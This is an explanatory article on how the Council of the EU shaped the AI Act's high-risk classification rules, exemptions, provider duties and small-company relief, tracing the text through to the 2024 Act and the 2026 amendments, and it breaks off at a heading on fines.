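# The Council of the EU's positions on high-risk classification and innovation measures in the AI Act

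## The draft high-risk rules and how the Council formed its position

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (AI). It bans a few practices, sets strict conditions for a larger class of "high-risk" systems and leaves most other software lightly regulated. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, proposed the law on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, then had to agree on the same text. On 6 December 2022 the Council agreed its general approach, which is its position on a draft law before it negotiates with the Parliament. The negotiating meetings that follow, which the Commission also takes part in, are called trilogues.

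A company may put a high-risk AI system on the EU market only if the system meets requirements on risk management, training data quality, technical documentation, automatic logs, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Most of the duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A bank or hospital that uses the system in its work is a deployer ("user" in the drafts of 2021 and 2022) and has fewer duties. National market surveillance authorities check products on the market and can order corrections. Nearly all of these rules apply only to high-risk systems, which makes the classification rule very important.

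### Two routes into the high-risk class

*Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act* (Gross, 2021), a Commission official's presentation to national delegates, gave recruitment and medical devices as examples of high risk. Each illustrates one of the two ways a system could be classed as high-risk under Article 6 of the Commission's draft.

The EU already has safety laws for many kinds of goods, including medical devices, machinery, toys and lifts, and the Commission listed these laws in Annex II. Under the product route, an AI system was high-risk if it was itself such a product, or a safety component of one, and the relevant law required a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks the product before it goes on sale. AI in goods that manufacturers could certify themselves did not qualify under this route. The Council kept the substance of this route but split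 it into two paragraphs, one for AI systems that are products and one for safety components.

Recruitment software qualified as high-risk through the other route, Annex III, which listed sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice. Within each area the Commission named particular uses, such as filtering job applications or scoring a person's credit. Article 6(2) of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) also classified the systems referred to in Annex III as high-risk, in a single sentence that set no further condition.

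The classification was automatic because the Commission had judged the risk of each use when it wrote the list. A provider only had to compare its system's intended purpose with the entries. How much the system contributed to a decision made no difference, so a tool that rejected applicants by itself and a tool that gave a recruiter a first sorting to check by hand were both high-risk. This made the rule predictable and hard to evade, but it also covered some systems that could do little harm. The wording of each entry set some limits. Estonia's delegation pointed out during the Council's talks that the entry on admission to schools and universities would not cover a program that corrects the grammar of an acceptance letter. Other governments wanted further limits, so the Council's general approach exempted Annex III systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a human action or decision.

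Article 7 of the draft also gave the Commission the power to add uses to the list by delegated act, a secondary rule that amends non-essential parts of a law and that the Parliament or the Council can block. A new use had to fall within one of the eight areas and pose at least as great a risk as the uses already listed. The draft did not give the Commission the power to remove uses.

### From working party to ministers

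The Council did most of its drafting in its Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society, where officials from the member states went through the proposal article by article. The presidency, which passes to a different member state every six months, chairs these talks and writes the compromise texts. Four presidencies worked on the proposal before ministers voted. Portugal opened the discussion with meetings and workshops between April and June 2021.

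Slovenia then held eight working party meetings between July and mid-November and a series of online workshops, including one on justice and home affairs. On 12 October it asked delegations for written comments on the first 29 articles, and 18 member states replied. Three days later it held an informal meeting of telecoms ministers solely on the AI Act. The result was a partial compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), dated 29 November. It covered Articles 1 to 7 and Annexes I to III, as Slovenia had run out of time for Articles 8 to 22. The classification of high-risk systems was therefore among the first parts the Council redrafted, and Slovenia rewrote all of Article 6.

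France addressed the remaining articles in batches between January and May 2022. It also revised provisions on policing and migration from across the draft, which telecoms and home affairs attachés examined jointly on 7 April. In June it combined all the parts into the first complete Council text, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), for a working party meeting on the 17th.

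The Czech presidency began its work on 5 July 2022 with a debate on a paper of policy options and used the outcome to draft a second compromise text. The working party discussed a third text on 22 and 29 September and a fourth on 25 October and 8 November. After a last round of written comments, the presidency sent a final version to Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors that prepares the Council's decisions and gives the presidency its negotiating mandate. On 18 November the ambassadors agreed unanimously to pass it unchanged to the telecoms ministers, although a qualified majority would have been enough. The ministers adopted it as the Council's general approach on 6 December. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) contains the text.

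### Changes to the list

Ministers removed three uses by public authorities from Annex III: deepfake detection by police, crime analytics (software that searches large data sets for hidden patterns and links between people), and checks on whether travel documents are authentic. They added safety components of critical digital infrastructure and, with an exception for small companies, risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance.

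The additions were broader in Slovenia's 2021 text, which covered insurance in general and systems that control emissions and pollution. The emissions and pollution entry was gone by the end of 2022. Of the three deletions, Slovenia had proposed only the removal of crime analytics.

The Council barely reduced the number of uses on the high-risk list, but it changed who had to comply. Police and border agencies gained some relief, while insurers and operators of digital infrastructure came under the rules. The high-risk class narrowed mainly through the exemption for accessory outputs.

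Smaller wording changes narrowed some entries and widened others. The Commission had listed all software that allocates tasks to workers. The Council limited this entry to allocation based on individual behaviour or personal traits, which excludes a program that assigns shifts by availability. In the law enforcement entries, the Council added systems that others use on behalf of law enforcement authorities, so that a police force could not avoid the rules by hiring a contractor.

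The Council made a larger change to Article 7, giving the Commission the power to remove uses from Annex III by delegated act, as well as add them. To remove a use, the Commission must show that the systems concerned no longer pose any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and that the deletion would not lower the overall level of protection under EU law. This standard is stricter than the one for additions, which only requires the Commission to show that a new use is as risky as those already listed.

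Estonia objected to one of the criteria in Article 7(2) by which the Commission was to judge risk. These criteria include how widely people use a system, how severe the harm could be, whether those affected can opt out and whether the outcome can be reversed. Under point (i) of the Czech drafts, the Commission also had to consider the size and likelihood of a system's benefits for individuals, groups or the public as a whole. Estonia asked for point (i) to be deleted in its comments of 4 October 2022, which circulated as the Council of the EU's *MEMBER STATE comments on first part of third compromise proposal on AIA*. It argued that the high-risk label is meant to reduce risk, so a system that endangers health or rights needs safeguards however useful it is. If point (i) was meant to let a large benefit excuse a provider from dealing with the risk, Estonia thought it would likely violate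 Article 52 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which governs when a law may limit Charter rights.

The legal half of this argument is the weaker one. Article 52 permits proportionate limits on rights in the general interest, so benefits have a place in that assessment, and Estonia made its charge conditional on a reading of point (i) that the drafters may not have intended. But the criterion fits poorly in Article 7(2), where the Commission has to decide whether one system's risk matches another's in severity and probability, because a benefit changes neither. The criterion could matter most for removals, since the Council told the Commission to apply the same criteria when deciding whether a significant risk remains, though the separate ban on lowering overall protection limits its effect. The Council kept point (i), and the vote in Coreper was unanimous, so Estonia accepted it in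 the end.

### The final Act and its new dates

The Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023, and the trilogues ended in an informal agreement on 9 December. According to European Sources Online, a database of EU documents, the Parliament endorsed the agreed text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. The Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July and entered into force on 1 August 2024.

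The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) keeps all five of the Council's changes to the list. Annex III omits police deepfake detection and crime analytics, and a new entry on identifying people at borders expressly excludes the verification of travel documents. The annex includes critical digital infrastructure and life and health insurance, and it keeps the narrower wording on allocating tasks to workers. The negotiators also added emotion recognition, biometric categorisation by sensitive traits, the monitoring of students during tests and systems meant to influence elections.

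Article 7 kept the power to remove uses, along with both conditions on that power. It also kept the criterion that Estonia opposed, which is now point (j) and mentions possible improvements in product safety. The new criteria include the nature and amount of the data that a system processes and how autonomously it acts.

Articles 6 and 7 and Annex III kept their numbers in the final Act, but the list of product laws moved from Annex II to Annex I. Most of the other provisions that the Council rewrote or added were renumbered. Several cover regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled schemes in which a company develops and tests an AI system under an authority's supervision before marketing it. Others cover real-world testing, the temporary trial of a system on real people or in real settings before it goes on the market. Some provide relief for small firms. EU law defines an SME as having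 fewer than 250 staff and a microenterprise as having fewer than 10, with financial ceilings for each.

| Council text, 2022 | Final Act, 2024 | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Article 23a | Article 25 | When another company takes on the provider's duties |
| Article 51 | Article 49 | Registration in the EU database |
| Article 53 | Articles 57 and 58 | Regulatory sandboxes |
| Article 54 | Article 59 | Reuse of personal data in sandboxes |
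| Article 54a | Article 60 | Real-world testing outside sandboxes |
| Article 54b | Article 61 | Informed consent of test subjects |
| Article 55 | Article 62 | Support for SMEs |
| Article 55a | Article 63 | Exemptions for particular operators |
| Article 71 | Article 99 | Penalties |

The high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for regulated products. But the technical standards that give providers a practical way to show compliance were late, and so were many of the national authorities. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from the Parliament's research service, explains that the Commission wanted the start of the rules to depend on the availability of standards and other compliance tools, with a latest possible date for each of the two categories. CCIA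 Europe, a trade association for technology companies, asked for fixed dates instead, while consumer and civil society groups opposed a delay. The Commission estimated that its proposed timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million.

The Council adopted its negotiating mandate on 13 March 2026, and the tracking service Digital Policy Alert dates the provisional deal with the Parliament to 7 May. The Parliament held its plenary vote on 16 June, as recorded in its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the Council approved the regulation on 29 June. The presidents of the two institutions signed it on 8 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original rules for Annex III systems were due to apply.

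The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets fixed dates for the requirements to apply: 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for those that take the product route. A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The legislators left Article 7 and the list in Annex III unchanged. They narrowed the product route by removing machinery from the direct scope of most of the Act. Instead, the Commission must add matching AI requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

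## The exemption for accessory outputs and the final Article 6

The Council's exemption in Article 6(3) covered only the uses listed in Annex III, not AI in regulated products. A listed system was high-risk unless its output was purely accessory to the action or decision it served and therefore unlikely to lead to a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

The Council explained "purely accessory" in recital 32, part of the preamble that helps courts interpret the articles. An output could count as purely accessory if it had only negligible or minor relevance to what a human did or decided. The recital's examples were document management and translation for informative purposes. Profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics or behaviour, "should not typically" count as accessory.

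Recital 32 and Article 6(3) did not quite match. Under the article, a system had to meet both conditions to be exempt, so a system with an important output stayed high-risk even if it could do little harm. Under the recital, an output made a system high-risk only if it was important enough to generate a significant risk, which suggests that a system with an important but harmless output would not be high-risk. The recital also did not explain how to treat an output of moderate importance, which has neither a "high degree of importance" nor merely minor relevance. A court would follow the article, because a recital cannot override it, but a company classifying its own product had a reason to cite the recital.

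The Council left such questions to the Commission, which would have to adopt implementing acts within a year of the Act's entry into force specifying when an output was purely accessory. A committee of member state representatives would vote on them. The Council wanted most of the Act to apply 36 months after entry into force, so providers would have had about two years to work with the definition. Article 6 did not require a provider that judged its system exempt to notify an authority, register the system or write down its reasons.

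### The wording in the Czech drafts

The Czech presidency opened its work with the Council of the European Union's *Options paper for the policy orientation debate on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), which includes the idea of judging a system by its output. The presidency suggested that governments that found Annex III too broad could keep the classification rule and shorten the list or make it more precise. Alternatively, they could add general criteria for significant risk, which each provider would apply to its own system.

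Under the remaining option, a listed system that made a fully automated decision would always be high-risk, while one that informed a human decision would be high-risk only if the information was significant for that decision. The presidency expected this to be easier for providers than general risk criteria. It proposed existing guidance on medical software as a starting point for defining significance.

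The second Czech draft, from July 2022, followed this option closely. According to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission's powers* (2022), the presidency also drew on the work of the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI and on the OECD's framework for classifying AI systems. Under the draft, a listed system was high-risk if its output took effect immediately, without a human having to validate it. It was also high-risk if its output was the sole basis for a human's decision, or was not purely accessory to that decision, and might therefore lead to a significant risk.

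Italy supported the approach in comments circulated by the Council, but called the term "purely accessory" "extremely vague" and asked for a definition or examples. Recital 32 of the general approach partly met this request by giving examples, but the Council never added the term to the definitions in Article 3.

The presidency dropped the provision on immediate effect in the third draft. Copies of the third and fourth drafts that have lost their strikethrough formatting still seem to contain it, but Estonia welcomed its removal when commenting on the third draft, in the paper the Council of the EU circulated on 4 October. Read literally, the provision covered even a program that translated or filed job applications without anyone checking the result. Dropping it allowed such tools to qualify for the exemption, but also ended the explicit guarantee that fully automated decisions would always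 be high-risk. This probably mattered little, because an output that is itself the decision can hardly be accessory to it.

Under the third draft, a listed system was high-risk "if" its output was not purely accessory. Estonia proposed "unless" instead, to make clear that accessory outputs were a limited exception, and suggested new wording for the implementing acts. The fourth draft, which the Council of the EU issued on 19 October, includes both changes. With "unless", a listed system is high-risk until someone shows that the exception applies, which weakens the provider's position when the evidence is unclear.

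### The Parliament's test and the trilogues

The Parliament also abandoned automatic classification in its position of June 2023. A system with a listed use would be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights or, in the case of critical infrastructure, to the environment. Providers would have to consider how severe, intense, likely and lasting the harm could be, and whether it could affect one person or many.

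A provider that believed its system posed no significant risk would have to send a reasoned notification to its national supervisory authority, or to a new EU AI Office if it planned to offer the system in more than one member state. A one-page summary could be enough. The authority would have three months to object, but the provider could start selling the system straight after notifying. It would risk a fine if it sold a system it had misclassified.

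The Parliament's exemption was wider in substance than the Council's because a provider could argue that its system was safe for any reason, including good design, not just because the output hardly mattered. But the procedure was much stricter, because the authorities would learn of every exemption and could review it.

More than a hundred civil society organisations, including European Digital Rights, opposed both versions in a joint statement of September 2023, *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act*. They objected that companies would decide for themselves whether the high-risk rules applied to them, and asked the legislators to restore the Commission's original Article 6. The criticism applied more strongly to the Council's text, under which authorities would receive no notice of a company's decision. The notifications required by the Parliament's text would have reduced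 this problem if the authorities had enough staff to read them within three months.

Spain, which held the presidency in the second half of 2023, proposed a compromise that it called a "rule-exception approach". The Council of the EU set it out in a note of 25 September. Listed systems would be high-risk by default, and a provider could exempt its own system by assessing it against three criteria:

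- The system performs a narrow procedural task of low complexity, such as labelling files.
- It confirms or improves an accessory factor in a human assessment without replacing the assessment.
- It prepares for an assessment, and the steps that follow typically lower the risk.

A system that profiled people could never be exempt. The provider would have to document its assessment, hand over the documentation on request and register the system in an EU database. Market surveillance authorities could make random checks and order corrections if they found a system misclassified. The presidency replaced the Parliament's advance notification with checks after the fact, but gave authorities information they would not have had under the Council's 2022 text.

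The two sides still disagreed about the criteria. According to the note, the Parliament wanted to loosen them to give providers more flexibility in classifying their systems. Talks on 2 and 3 October ended without agreement.

On 13 October the Parliament's Legal Service produced a paper on Articles 6 and 7 and Annex III. After the news site Euractiv mentioned it, Alexander Schmalenberger asked the Parliament for a copy of what he called the legal office's opinion on the "filters". The Parliament replied that its Legal Service had not drawn up a formal legal opinion on the matter and that the document was an informal "non-paper" (Schmalenberger 2023, *The EU Parliament's legal office opinion on high-risk classification 'filters'*). It then published the document. At the next trilogue, on 24 October, the negotiators agreed on the classification mechanism, as the Council later reported in a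 note, and kept the exemption.

### The final rule

Article 6(3) of the 2024 Act exempts a listed system that does not pose a significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Recital 53 explains that such a system does not affect the substance, and therefore the outcome, of a decision, whether human or automated. A provider can use the exemption if the system meets any one of four conditions.

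| Purpose of the system | Examples in recital 53 |
|---|---|
| To perform a narrow procedural task | Turning unstructured data into structured data; sorting incoming documents into categories; detecting duplicate applications |
| To improve the result of a completed human activity | Improving the language of a document that someone has already drafted |
| To detect patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a human properly reviews it | Checking whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading pattern |
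| To perform a preparatory task for an assessment relevant to a listed use | Indexing and searching files; translating initial documents |

The condition on decision patterns was not among Spain's three criteria in September. The negotiators also removed the words "of low complexity" from the condition on procedural tasks and "accessory" from the one on improving human work. Both terms would have limited the exemption.

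The text is somewhat unclear about how the conditions relate to the general test. Under Article 6(3), the exemption "shall apply" where a system meets one of them, which suggests that the provider does not have to prove separately that the system poses no significant risk. On that reading, a harmless system that meets none of the conditions stays high-risk, and one that meets a condition is exempt even if it turns out to cause harm. An authority that wants to avoid exempting harmful systems has to interpret words such as "narrow" and "preparatory" strictly.

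A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption. The Council's 2022 text dealt with profiling only in a recital, where the word "typically" allowed exceptions. The negotiators put the rule in the article itself and allowed no exceptions.

Under Article 6(4), a provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment before marketing the system, register, and show the documentation to national authorities on request. If a market surveillance authority has sufficient reason to doubt the classification, Article 80 requires it to evaluate the system. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it must require the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. A provider that misclassified its system to avoid those rules faces a fine.

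The Commission must issue guidelines on Article 6, with a comprehensive list of examples of high-risk and exempt systems. These guidelines are not binding, unlike the implementing acts the Council had wanted, and member states do not vote on them. The Commission only has to consult the AI Board, which is made up of member states' representatives.

The Commission can also change the four conditions by delegated act. It may add or modify conditions if it has concrete and reliable evidence that some listed systems pose no significant risk. It must delete a condition if similar evidence shows this is necessary to maintain the level of protection. No change may lower the overall level of protection. The Council's version gave the Commission no equivalent power, so the final rule is less certain in its details but easier to correct.

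### Three recruitment tools

Suppose a company sells employers three recruitment programs, one that translates CVs, one that sorts applications into folders and one that ranks candidates.

The translation program would probably have been exempt under the Council's 2022 test, since recital 32 named translation for informative purposes and the employer still judges the candidate. But a mistranslated qualification could cost someone an interview, and a provider that knew of frequent errors might have struggled to show that no significant risk was likely. The final Act gives translation of initial documents as an example of a preparatory task, so the provider can claim the exemption on that ground, but it has to document and register its decision.

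The sorting program's classification depends on what it sorts by. If it files applications by vacancy, language or date of receipt, it is managing documents in the sense of recital 32 and performing a narrow procedural task under the final rule. If it separates strong candidates from weak ones, it is evaluating people, even though the recruiter sees only a set of folders. Its output is then no longer accessory, and it engages in profiling if it uses personal data to judge each applicant.

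The ranking program would be high-risk under both versions. Under the 2022 version, though, the word "typically" in recital 32 would have allowed its provider to argue that the ranking was only a suggestion and that recruiters read every application themselves. That argument fails under the final Act because a program that scores people on their work history and skills is profiling them, and human review afterwards does not exempt it.

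### Estonia's objections and the final text

Estonia warned in October 2022 that the accessory test could exempt systems that support human decisions without making them. It cited empirical evidence that tools that only give a human suggestions or inputs had caused some of the most problematic cases for fundamental rights. The final Article 6 addresses much of this concern because it does not exempt systems that profile people, and most tools that help employers or officials assess people do so by evaluating their personal data.

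The bar on exempting systems that profile people does not cover every kind of decision support. A program that finds precedents for a judge need not profile anyone, and its provider could describe the search as preparation for the judge's assessment, even though the choice of cases could influence the ruling. Whether such a program is exempt will depend on how strictly authorities read the condition on preparatory tasks, so Estonia's point still has some merit.

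Estonia also argued that providers would interpret "purely accessory" in different ways, which would weaken compliance and make supervision harder. It said that, in four years of experience with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), disputes about scope had undermined enforcement. The four conditions in the final Article 6 are more concrete than the "purely accessory" test, and the examples in recital 53 help clarify them, but providers must still make the first judgement about how to apply terms such as "narrow" and "materially".

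Another problem was that providers have to classify a system before they know how customers will use it. One customer may treat a score as a minor factor in its decisions, while another relies on the same score entirely. Estonia expected many providers to be unable to tell during development whether the Act's requirements applied to them. The final conditions refer to what the provider intends the system to do, which makes it easier to classify in advance. This helps the provider more than the people affected, because a customer may rely on the output far more heavily than the provider intended.

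Estonia saw that a provider could exploit this gap by requiring customers, by contract, to use a system only in an accessory way, and so avoid its duties while customers did otherwise. The Act makes such a clause less useful because it defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's advertising and technical documentation as well as its instructions. A company therefore cannot easily advertise a decision tool and disclaim that use in the contract. Registration, checks and fines add some deterrence. Under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties.

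As an alternative to the accessory test, Estonia suggested a list of exempt uses, perhaps in a separate annex, which the Commission could update and member states could take steps to modify. The final Act similarly contains a short list of permitted purposes that the Commission can amend, but it gives national governments no procedure of their own for starting a change. Of Estonia's proposals for Article 6(3), this was the closest to the final text, although Estonia is not credited with the idea in the trilogue records.

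### The guidelines and the register

The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish its guidelines, six months before the original start date for Annex III systems. The Commission did not release a draft until May, and opened it to public consultation until 23 June. Bollard, King and colleagues reported these dates in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026), and noted that the draft dealt only with classification and that guidance on the resulting duties would follow. If the 2026 amending regulation had not postponed the rules, providers would have had less than three months to comply after seeing the draft.

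Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* describes the draft as three documents, on general principles, regulated products and Annex III. The Commission holds that human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because it cannot change the system's intended purpose or area of use. Human oversight is instead one of the requirements for high-risk systems.

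This is a clear change from the Czech options paper, in which the presence of a human decision-maker could lead to an exemption. The four conditions still refer to human work, for example by covering tools that improve a completed human activity. That is consistent with the change if the exemption depends on the task the system performs and not on whether someone checks it. Having a recruiter approve each result of the ranking program would then not make it exempt, while a program that only corrects the recruiter's finished notes could remain exempt.

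Article 49(2) of the 2024 Act requires providers to register systems they have exempted. They must enter the system's purpose in the EU database, the condition they rely on and a short summary of their reasons. For law enforcement, migration and border control, the entry goes into a section closed to the public. The register lets authorities find these systems. Without it, the duty to hand over documentation on request would be less useful, because authorities would often not know whom to ask.

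In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this registration duty to reduce administrative costs, though providers would still have to document their assessments. The Council restored the duty in its negotiating mandate of March 2026, although its own 2022 general approach had not required exempted systems to be registered. The regulation adopted in June 2026 kept the duty.

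## Provider obligations and relief for small companies

A provider that cannot use the exemption must meet two sets of rules. Articles 8 to 15 cover the system, including its training data and accuracy, and Articles 16 to 23 cover the company that makes it. In 2022 the Council kept this structure but loosened several duties. It also redrafted the rules on companies that take over a system from its original provider, and added relief for small firms.

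### Risk management

Under Article 9, a provider must look for risks throughout a system's life, reduce them and make sure that any remaining risk is acceptable. The Commission's draft covered all known and foreseeable risks. It also required the provider to evaluate reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that can be predicted from ordinary human behaviour. For example, an employer might buy a program for ranking job applicants and then use it to decide whom to dismiss.

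The Council required providers to identify only the risks "most likely to occur" in view of the system's intended purpose, and deleted the duty to evaluate misuse. It also excluded risks that the provider could not reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

Looking only for likely risks is a poor way to make a system safe, because an unlikely failure can do the most damage. A fault in a water company's control system might occur only once in twenty years, but it could leave a city without water. Deleting misuse from Article 9 also made the text inconsistent. Providers no longer had to study foreseeable misuse, but Article 14 still required human oversight to prevent or minimise its risks.

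The Parliament put foreseeable misuse into the main duty to identify risks. The Council of the EU's note of 25 September 2023 shows that the negotiators had provisionally accepted this and dropped the words "most likely to occur". They kept the exclusion of risks that a provider cannot reasonably reduce. The 2024 Act has the same exclusion but makes misuse a separate point again, as in the Commission's draft. A provider may still argue that some kinds of misuse are beyond its control, but this will often be difficult, because a clear warning to customers counts as technical information, which is one way to reduce risk.

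The final text also kept two smaller Council changes to these rules. The Commission had told providers to consider the state of the art when choosing measures against risk. The Council moved this instruction to Article 8, where it applies to all the requirements for high-risk systems. The Commission had also merged the Article 9 duties with existing risk procedures, but only for banks. The Council gave the same option to any provider that already has to manage risks under other EU laws.

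### Data, logs and human checks

The Commission wanted training, validation and testing data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Hardly any large data set is free of errors, so many providers could not have complied with the literal wording. The Commission also put breaches of the data rules in the highest category of fines, together with prohibited practices.

The Council required data to be free of errors and complete only "to the best extent possible", and moved breaches of this requirement to the middle category of fines. Both changes are in the final Act. The negotiators added that providers should judge errors and completeness in view of the system's intended purpose. They also softened "representative" to "sufficiently representative", as the Parliament had proposed.

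The Council also narrowed the duty to examine data for bias. The Commission had referred to possible biases in general, but the Council included only those likely to affect health and safety or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. The final Act adds biases that harm fundamental rights and requires providers to take measures against the biases they find. Providers sometimes need sensitive personal data to do this, such as people's ethnic origin. The EU's 2026 amending regulation moves the permission to use such data into a new Article 4a and extends it, under strict conditions, to deployers and to providers of systems that are not high-risk.

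The Commission would have required providers to keep automatic logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, without a minimum. The Council replaced this with at least six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, provide otherwise. The final Act combines the two, requiring providers to keep logs for an appropriate period of at least six months. If rejected job applicants often complain after eight months, for example, six months may be too short. Providers only have to keep logs under their control. An employer that runs hiring software on its own servers must keep the logs stored there for at least six months.

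The Commission's proposal for Article 14 required two people to confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as facial recognition, before anyone acted on it. The Council allowed EU or national law to waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate. The final Act keeps this exception, which lets legislators remove a safeguard in areas where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

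### Quality management

Article 17 requires providers to have written procedures for design, testing, data management, incident reporting and other tasks, and to describe who in the company is responsible for them. The Commission had already made these duties proportionate to the size of the provider's organisation, and the Council kept that rule. The Council added that providers that must run a quality management system under another EU law, such as makers of medical devices, could include the AI procedures in that system.

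The Commission had let banks comply with financial rules on internal governance instead of setting up a separate quality management system. The Council extended this to other regulated financial institutions but required them to set up their own arrangements for risk management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. The final Act keeps both changes. It also requires providers of any size to work with the rigour needed to make their systems comply, which limits how much a small company can leave out.

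### When another company becomes the provider

In the Commission's draft, Article 28 treated a company as the provider of a high-risk system that somebody else had developed if the company sold it under its own name, substantially modified it or changed its intended purpose. The Council replaced these rules with Article 23a, which covered four situations.

- A company puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. The two companies may divide the duties differently by contract.
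- A company makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system.
- A company changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, and the new purpose makes it high-risk.
- A company markets a general-purpose AI system, which can serve many different purposes, as a high-risk system or as part of one.

Suppose one company sells a program that summarises texts, and another turns it into a tool for marking university exams. The Commission's article mentioned changes of purpose only for systems that were already high-risk, so it did not clearly cover this case. Under Article 23a, the second company would be the provider of a new high-risk system and have to meet all the duties in Article 16.

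The Council released the first provider from its role when another company rebranded or substantially modified its system. The Commission had not done so for rebranding, which could have left two companies with the same duties. But the Council did not require the first provider to help its successor. A company that rebranded a recruitment program would have needed to document how the original developer had trained and tested it, and the developer could have refused to share that information unless a contract required it to.

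The Council also moved the rules on product manufacturers into Article 23a. A manufacturer counted as the provider of a high-risk safety component if it sold the component under its own name as part of a machine or medical device.

Article 25 of the final Act keeps most of this structure. It includes general-purpose systems in the rule on changes of purpose, and releases the first provider from the provider's obligations in every case. The first provider must still cooperate closely with the new one and give it the necessary information, technical access and other help. This duty does not apply if the first provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

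The European Union's 2026 regulation makes the duty to cooperate more specific. Where relevant, the first provider must supply sufficient technical documentation, describe known limitations and failures, and give targeted access for testing and validation. Authorities can now fine a company that does not cooperate. The regulation keeps the exception for suppliers that rule out high-risk uses, and this could weaken the duty considerably. A large software company can rule out those uses in its standard terms, and a small customer will rarely have the bargaining power to change them.

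### Less paperwork for small companies

The Council's position would have let SMEs replace the technical documentation listed in Annex IV with equivalent documents that met the same objectives, unless the authority considered this inappropriate. A small developer could have used its existing engineering records, but it might not have known whether they were good enough until an authority examined them. The final Article 11 gives SMEs less freedom but more certainty. They must cover every element of Annex IV but may do so on a simplified form that the Commission provides. Notified bodies, which carry out third-party assessments, must accept the form.

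The Council's most generous measure, in Article 55a, exempted microenterprises from all quality management requirements, provided they had no partner or linked enterprises. In EU law, a partner enterprise typically holds at least 25% of another firm's capital or votes, while a linked enterprise controls another firm or is controlled by it. The condition stopped a large group from avoiding the rules by moving its AI work to a subsidiary small enough to qualify.

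Exempt firms still had to manage risks, monitor their AI systems after sale and report serious incidents. But the Council did not adapt the conformity assessment to the exemption. Providers that assessed their own AI systems under Annex VI had to verify that their quality management system complied with Article 17, and an exempt firm might not have had one.

Article 63 of the final Act replaced the exemption with simplified compliance for the same group of microenterprises. The Commission must issue guidelines on which elements of quality management these companies may simplify, and the simplification must not lower the level of protection. This is a much smaller concession than the exemption, and its value depends on the guidelines. It also avoids the gap in the conformity assessment, because every provider must have some form of quality management.

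Article 55a also exempted SMEs without partner or linked enterprises from the Council's requirements for general-purpose AI systems. The negotiators later replaced those requirements with rules on general-purpose AI models and did not carry over the exemption.

### Fees, sandboxes and advice

The Commission's draft gave small providers, defined as micro and small enterprises, lower conformity assessment fees and priority access to regulatory sandboxes. It gave start-ups priority access as well. The Council extended both benefits to medium-sized companies. Its rule on fees, which the final Act keeps, requires reductions in proportion to a provider's size, market size and other relevant indicators.

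Fee reductions will help few providers of Annex III systems, since most assess their own systems and pay no outside body. Only the biometric systems in Annex III can require a third-party assessment. The reductions matter more to small makers of regulated products.

Article 62 of the final Act keeps priority access to sandboxes but limits it to SMEs with a registered office or branch in the EU. Other SMEs can still apply. All applicants must meet the eligibility and selection criteria, so priority does not guarantee a place.

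The Council also told the Commission to provide standard templates when the AI Board asked for them, run a single online information platform, organise information campaigns and promote good practice in public procurement. The final Act gives these tasks to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The Act also requires member states to help SMEs take part in developing technical standards. This could be valuable because large companies can more easily afford to send experts to the meetings.

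### Small lenders and insurers

Some small companies would have been exempt from the high-risk rules. The Commission's entry on credit scoring excluded systems that micro and small enterprises put into service for their own use. The Council kept this exception and added a similar one when it put life and health insurance on the high-risk list. A small lender could therefore have built a program to score its own customers without meeting the high-risk requirements, but a small developer that sold the same program to other lenders could not have used the exception.

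In September 2023, Spain's presidency proposed giving up both exceptions. In its note to the ambassadors, the Council of the EU described this as the only point where the compromise list of high-risk uses departed from the Council's mandate. The presidency offered the change as a compromise, and also argued that a harmful system's effect on fundamental rights would not depend on the company's size.

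For an individual applicant this is plainly true, since an unfair refusal does the same damage whether the lender has 20 employees or 20,000. A faulty system may do less total harm at a small lender, which has fewer customers. That could justify lighter paperwork or lower fines, but it is a weak reason to give those customers none of the protections for high-risk systems. The final Annex III contains neither exception, though its credit-scoring entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud, whatever the size of the company that uses them.

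### Lower limits on fines

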